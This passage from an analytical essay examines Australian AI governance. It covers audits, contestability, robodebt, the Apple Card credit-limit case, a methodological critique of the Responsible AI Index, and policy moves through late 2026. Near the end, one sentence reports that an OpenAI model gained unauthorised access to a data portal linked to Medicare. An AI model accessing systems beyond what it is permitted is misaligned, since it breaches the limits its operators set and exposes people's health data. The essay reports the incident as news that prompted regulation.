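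Training also addresses both gaps. Developers need to learn the business they are automating, managers need to learn to set ethical as well as commercial objectives, and directors need to know enough about AI to decide when not to use it.

Independent audits mainly address the monitoring gap. An auditor can find technical flaws that the builders missed and tell directors whether the system is under proper control, much as financial auditors do with accounts. Auditors can work for the organisation they audit, provided it manages their conflicts of interest. The face recognition studies offer some support for auditing, but outsiders conducted them and published the results, naming the companies. An internal audit that only the board reads creates no public pressure, so it may not have the same effect.

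Buyers remain accountable for the systems they buy, so they need to check their suppliers. The maker of NarxCare, an American system that flags patients who may be hiding an opioid addiction, does not clearly disclose how it works. Caetano and colleagues cite a press report of a study in which a fifth of the wrong flags were for cancer patients, who naturally see several specialists. A doctor who doesn't know whether the system allows for this cannot judge a flag properly, and may refuse painkillers to someone in severe pain. This monitoring gap exists from the day of purchase. Caetano and colleagues recommend asking suppliers what they tested the system on and which biases they know about, and signing a contract that requires them to fix faults promptly.

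The most promising idea is to let people correct mistakes before a decision takes effect, which Caetano and colleagues call "preemptive contestability". The organisation shows the person the data and the provisional decision, and provides an easy way to point out errors. This narrows the control gap by restoring a check on bad inputs. In one case, a camera system misread the text on someone's T-shirt as a number plate, and a motorist was fined. The notice included the photographs, so the motorist could phone and have the fine removed before paying it.

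But robodebt also gave people a chance to respond first. Beach explains that recipients had to provide enough information to explain the discrepancy, and failing to do so resulted in a debt. This helped some people, because officials could assess their actual income if they sent in payslips or bank statements. For everyone else, the scheme treated silence as proof that they owed money. The motorist could see the mistake in a photograph, but a welfare recipient might have had to reconstruct several years of casual work and find a legal flaw that the government had not admitted. The Federal Court of Australia noted that many recipients were poorly equipped to challenge the debts. Contestability therefore needs a further rule, which Caetano and colleagues do not spell out, that the organisation must have enough evidence to justify the decision even if nobody replies.

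The most technical proposal in *Checkmate Humanity* is the impact control panel, which would let managers change how a system affects people as well as monitor those effects on a dashboard. A bank manager could compare several balances between revenue and fairness and choose one, and the software would translate the choice into the system's mathematical settings. This would give managers who can't read code some of the control they lack.

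In 2022 such panels were still at an early stage, and the Gradient Institute had released a prototype. But a panel can only show effects someone has chosen to measure. The government expected the budget package that included robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, and a panel that tracked savings might have made the scheme look like a success.

None of these controls would do much about officials who conceal a legal problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback, but also checks from outside the department. It called for a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear path to review and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems for fairness, bias and usability.

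The government has moved slowly. A public consultation on the framework ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). The framework still did not exist in September 2026, when independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to create it, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney (2026) acknowledges that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards.

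## Surveys of voluntary principles and the case for regulation

Australia still has no binding framework for automated government decisions, but it has had voluntary principles for AI in general since November 2019. Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2022* lists all eight AI Ethics Principles:

- **Human, social and environmental wellbeing:** AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment.
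- **Human-centred values:** they should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
- **Fairness:** they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
- **Privacy protection and security:** they should respect privacy rights and keep data secure.
- **Reliability and safety:** they should work reliably and for their intended purpose.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when an AI system significantly affects them, and be able to find out when they are dealing with one.
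- **Contestability:** people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or output.
- **Accountability:** the people responsible for each stage of a system should be identifiable and answer for its outcomes, and human oversight should be possible.

Wallace told UNSW BusinessThink that the principles are "just good business", and the first five would suit almost any company. The last three are more specific, and Wallace explained them using the example of a credit card.

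### The Apple Card

In Wallace's account, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and his wife applied for the Apple Card with identical finances, and he got ten times her credit limit. Wallace assumed the developers had trained the algorithm on historical data that marked women as riskier borrowers.

Under the principle of contestability, Wozniak's wife could challenge her limit, and the bank would need a process that could also handle every other woman with the same complaint. Under explainability, the bank would have to tell her how the system reached its decision. Wallace wanted companies to replace "black box" models, whose workings people can't follow, with "white box" models they can inspect. Under accountability, the bank and its supplier would probably have to compensate her for any harm.

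Wallace first named the bank as Wells Fargo but later in the interview correctly said it was Goldman Sachs. Wozniak did make the complaint, and PaymentsJournal quotes him as saying that he and his wife had no separate accounts or assets, and that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction".

New York's financial regulator investigated the accusation of discrimination by examining nearly 400,000 applications from the state. According to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021), the regulator found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment (treating women differently because they are women) or disparate impact (a neutral rule that puts women at an unjustified disadvantage). It published its findings in March 2021, more than six months before the podcast episode appeared, but Wallace didn't mention them.

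The investigation examined whether the bank had broken the law in one state, so it does not prove that every couple got sensible credit limits. But spouses who share all their accounts can have different credit histories, for example if only one had borrowed before they married.

The regulator did find problems with customer service and transparency. Banking Dive reports that approved applicants originally had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms, which is hardly "timely". The companies changed this policy after the investigation began. According to a US consumer finance order, CFPB (2024), Goldman's board heard four days before the launch that the system for handling cardholders' disputes was "not fully ready". That system did not cover complaints about credit limits, but the warning suggests that handling objections was not a priority.

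The Apple Card is therefore a good example of weak contestability, but not of a biased algorithm. Even a customer whose credit limit is correct needs an explanation, because without one she can't tell whether it is.

### How the Responsible AI Index worked in 2021 and 2022

*Checkmate Humanity* has a chapter on the Responsible AI Index, a survey that tries to measure whether organisations act on principles like these. The book must rely on the index's 2021 edition, because fieldwork for the next edition ran from 24 October to 9 November 2022, after the book's launch.

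Three-quarters of an organisation's score came from one manager rating its performance from 0 to 10 on 16 statements. The statements covered leadership, governance, skills, data and monitoring, which were weighted equally. The other quarter came from how many of 13 actions the organisation had taken, such as checking its algorithms for bias or getting legal advice about liability. Fifth Quadrant then rebased the total to 100.

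Suppose a company's self-ratings average 8 out of 10 and it has taken 3 of the 13 actions. Before any rebasing, its score is:

0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × (3 ÷ 13 × 100) ≈ 60 + 6 = 66

The Index had four bands: "Planning" (below 50), "Initiating" (50 to 64), "Developing" (65 to 79) and "Maturing" (80 or more). The company therefore counts as "Developing", although it has taken fewer than a quarter of the actions.

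The count of actions was supposed to correct for managers who rate their organisations too generously, but it had too little weight to do this. A company that gave itself perfect marks but had taken no action would have scored 75 before rebasing, which also counts as "Developing".

### What the first two surveys found

Gradient Institute's *Australian organisations lack maturity in responsible AI* reports that 416 organisations scored an average of about 62 out of 100 in 2021, and 8 percent were classed as "Maturing". In 2022, 439 organisations again averaged 62, but only 15 of them (3 percent) were "Maturing".

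All 13 actions were less common in the 2022 sample than in the 2021 sample. The adoption rates add up to an average of about 3.8 actions per organisation in 2021 and 3.0 in 2022. The average score still rose by half a point, because managers tended to rate their organisations more highly. The share of respondents who had heard of the AI Ethics Principles also grew, from 57 to 70 percent, even though fewer organisations were acting on them.

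Fifth Quadrant (2023) publicised the 2022 results as an "action gap": 82 percent of organisations believed they followed best practice, but only 24 percent were taking deliberate steps to develop AI responsibly. The 24 percent is probably the average share of responsible practices adopted, not the share of organisations taking any action, because organisations already using AI had adopted an average of 3.6 out of 15 practices. The 82 percent appears to be the average agreement across eight principles, each of which 78 to 85 percent of respondents agreed their organisation followed. Most likely, then, organisations claimed to follow most of the principles but had adopted about a quarter of the practices, which is still a large gap.

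Contestability had one of the widest gaps. About 80 percent of respondents agreed that they had a timely process for challenging their AI systems, but only about 23 percent had set up a way for people to get redress. Many of those who agreed may have been thinking of an ordinary complaints line.

### The new method and the later results

Fifth Quadrant removed self-ratings from the score in its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024). An organisation now gets two points for each responsible practice it has adopted and one for each it plans to adopt. The average score fell from 62 to 44, but Fifth Quadrant warns against comparing most of the 2024 data with earlier years, so the fall is not evidence that organisations had become less responsible.

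In 2025 the Index covered 45 practices, and 418 organisations averaged 43. Twelve percent were "Leading", the new top band for scores of 70 or more, compared with 8 percent a year earlier. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) also gives results for individual practices:

- 36 percent had a formal process for challenging AI decisions.
- 30 percent had a way to provide redress if a system harmed the public.
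- 25 percent had clearly assigned responsibility for using AI responsibly.
- 21 percent had checked suppliers' performance claims for AI systems that they could not fully inspect.

The new method is better because it is harder to exaggerate about a specific practice than about general performance. Organisations in the lowest band averaged 16 out of 100 in 2025, yet they rated their own ability to build responsible AI at more than 6 out of 10. But the new score gives too much credit for plans. An organisation that had adopted none of the 45 practices but planned to adopt all of them would score 50, enough to enter the "Implementing" band.

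Nearly 250 organisations have since scored themselves with an online version of the Index. They averaged 44 in the 2026 results, published in Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. Only 20 percent had robust processes to detect unintended consequences and declining performance in live systems, and 21 percent offered redress to members of the public harmed by a system. By comparison, 45 percent had a committee for AI risk or governance.

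### How far to trust the Index

All of these figures are self-reported, and Fifth Quadrant did not check whether the practices existed. Managers usually want their organisation to look good, so the real adoption rates may be lower. Some respondents may also under-report, since a technology chief at a large company may not know what its lawyers have done.

The 2022, 2024 and 2025 samples came from online business panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. The samples covered organisations with at least 20 employees that were using AI or preparing to. They were not random, so the results are a rough guide to Australian organisations of that kind. The 2022 panel had too many technology and telecommunications companies, so Fifth Quadrant weighted that year's results to match the 2021 sample.

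The 2026 sample is weaker because the organisations chose to take part. Fifth Quadrant argues that its average of 44 is a fair national figure because the 2025 panel averaged 43. But the two groups differ a lot in other ways. In 2025, 28 percent of organisations had engaged their business leaders on responsible AI, compared with 53 percent in 2026. The 2026 sample also had a larger share of organisations in both the top band (21 percent, compared with 12) and the bottom band (31 percent, compared with 17). Groups this different can have similar averages by coincidence, so the match is little reason to trust either number.

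Wallace also has a conflict of interest, because she owns the Index jointly with Fifth Quadrant, a firm she co-founded, and both have sold services that help organisations use AI responsibly. Low scores help promote those services. IAG, an insurer that founded the Gradient Institute, sponsored the first two editions, and the government's National AI Centre sponsored those of 2024 and 2025. These interests don't make the results wrong, and Fifth Quadrant publishes enough of its method for others to find the weaknesses.

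The Index is good enough to support the modest conclusion that most of the organisations in these samples had not adopted most of the practices, even by their own account. It is much less reliable as a measure of progress from year to year.

### Wallace's advice to boards

Wallace later used the Index to support her call for training directors and executives, telling Fifth Quadrant that responsible AI "starts at the top". In 2022, organisations whose chief executive drove the AI strategy averaged 66 on the Index, compared with 61 for the others.

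A five-point gap is weak evidence that the chief executives made the difference. The score consisted mostly of self-ratings, which an enthusiastic boss could raise just by making managers more confident. Organisations that already take AI seriously may also be more likely to put the chief executive in charge.

The 2026 figures suggest that educating leaders is not enough. While 53 percent of organisations had engaged their leaders, only 20 percent had robust monitoring of live systems, so at least 33 percent had engaged their leaders but lacked such monitoring. A board that follows Wallace's advice should also ask for proof that someone is watching the systems already in use and that customers can get mistakes corrected.

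Wallace also tells companies that responsible AI provides "a significant competitive advantage", but her evidence is the opinion of survey respondents. In 2022, 36 percent thought it gave their organisation a significant advantage, and 52 percent a slight one. If the benefit were large and obvious, companies would adopt these practices without a law, but most haven't.

### The case for binding rules

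Wallace argued for regulation on the podcast, saying that the government had to take "a much stronger role" and needed "stronger teeth", and that politicians had to learn about AI quickly. She thought that technology giants were not providing leadership and that the risk of human extinction made the issue more serious. She welcomed $124 million for AI in the federal budget, much of it for education, and sat on the committee that would help allocate it.

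Wallace added that early rules could give Australia a competitive advantage as a supplier of responsible AI. This could happen if buyers abroad want systems that meet strict standards, but compliance costs could also drive developers elsewhere. She offered no evidence and did not specify what the rules should require or who should enforce them.

The Index supports regulation better than these arguments do. Three years after the government published its principles, most respondents had heard of them, but the average organisation had taken only about three of the 13 actions. Knowing about the principles was clearly not enough. However, no edition of the Index compares organisations under binding rules with organisations under voluntary ones, so it doesn't show that binding rules would work better. Robodebt also shows that a government can break existing laws.

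The Apple Card case complicates Wallace's claim that AI was "pretty much" unregulated. Fair lending law applied to Goldman's algorithm just as it would have applied to a loan officer. AppleInsider's *Goldman Sachs cleared of Apple Card discrimination claims* reports that the regulator reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and analysed the applications. No customer could have done that, and a voluntary principle would not have obliged the bank to cooperate. The case is therefore a good argument for enforceable law and regulators with access to data, but it does not show that the law has to be specific to AI.

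### Australian policy since the book

For several years after the book came out, Australia mostly produced more detailed voluntary guidance. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 had ten "guardrails":

1. accountability and governance
2. risk management
3. data governance and protection
4. testing and monitoring
5. human oversight
6. transparency
7. contestability
8. supply chain transparency
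9. compliance
10. stakeholder engagement

The guardrails were more like a list of tasks than the eight principles were. In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced them with the Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six essential practices and puts more emphasis on reviewing systems once they are in use. The Index suggests this emphasis was sensible.

A month later the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute. Dudley-Nicholson's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* reports that the institute would assess AI technologies, recommend changes to the law and ensure that companies comply with existing laws. The ministers' release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Australian Government, 2025), lists softer tasks for it, such as evaluating new capabilities, sharing information and supporting "timely actions". At the end of that month the government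 published a National AI Plan that rejected a standalone AI law in favour of existing laws, according to The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025).

This position lasted less than a year. The government promised a set of Australian Standards for AI in *AI in Australia's interests*, a July 2026 release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, and the legislation would probably reach parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

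A security breach then made the matter more urgent. In September the government ordered a review after OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), these companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose significant penalties.

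White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that the government is also considering making it a crime for an AI company to do too little to stop its models from behaving harmfully.

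These plans have the "teeth" that Wallace wanted in 2021, but they are not yet law. They also apply mainly to the companies that build the most powerful models, whereas *Checkmate Humanity* and the Index are mostly about the organisations that use AI. The plans would probably not cover a bank with a modest credit model.

A privacy rule will affect such a bank soonest. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, notes that having a person review the output doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. Neely also warns boards that piecemeal rules never feel urgent, because each one looks narrow.

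The new duty puts part of the transparency principle into law. An Australian in the position of Wozniak's wife could learn from the lender's privacy policy that software had helped set her credit limit, but the lender would not have to explain in the policy why her limit was a tenth of her husband's or how to challenge it.
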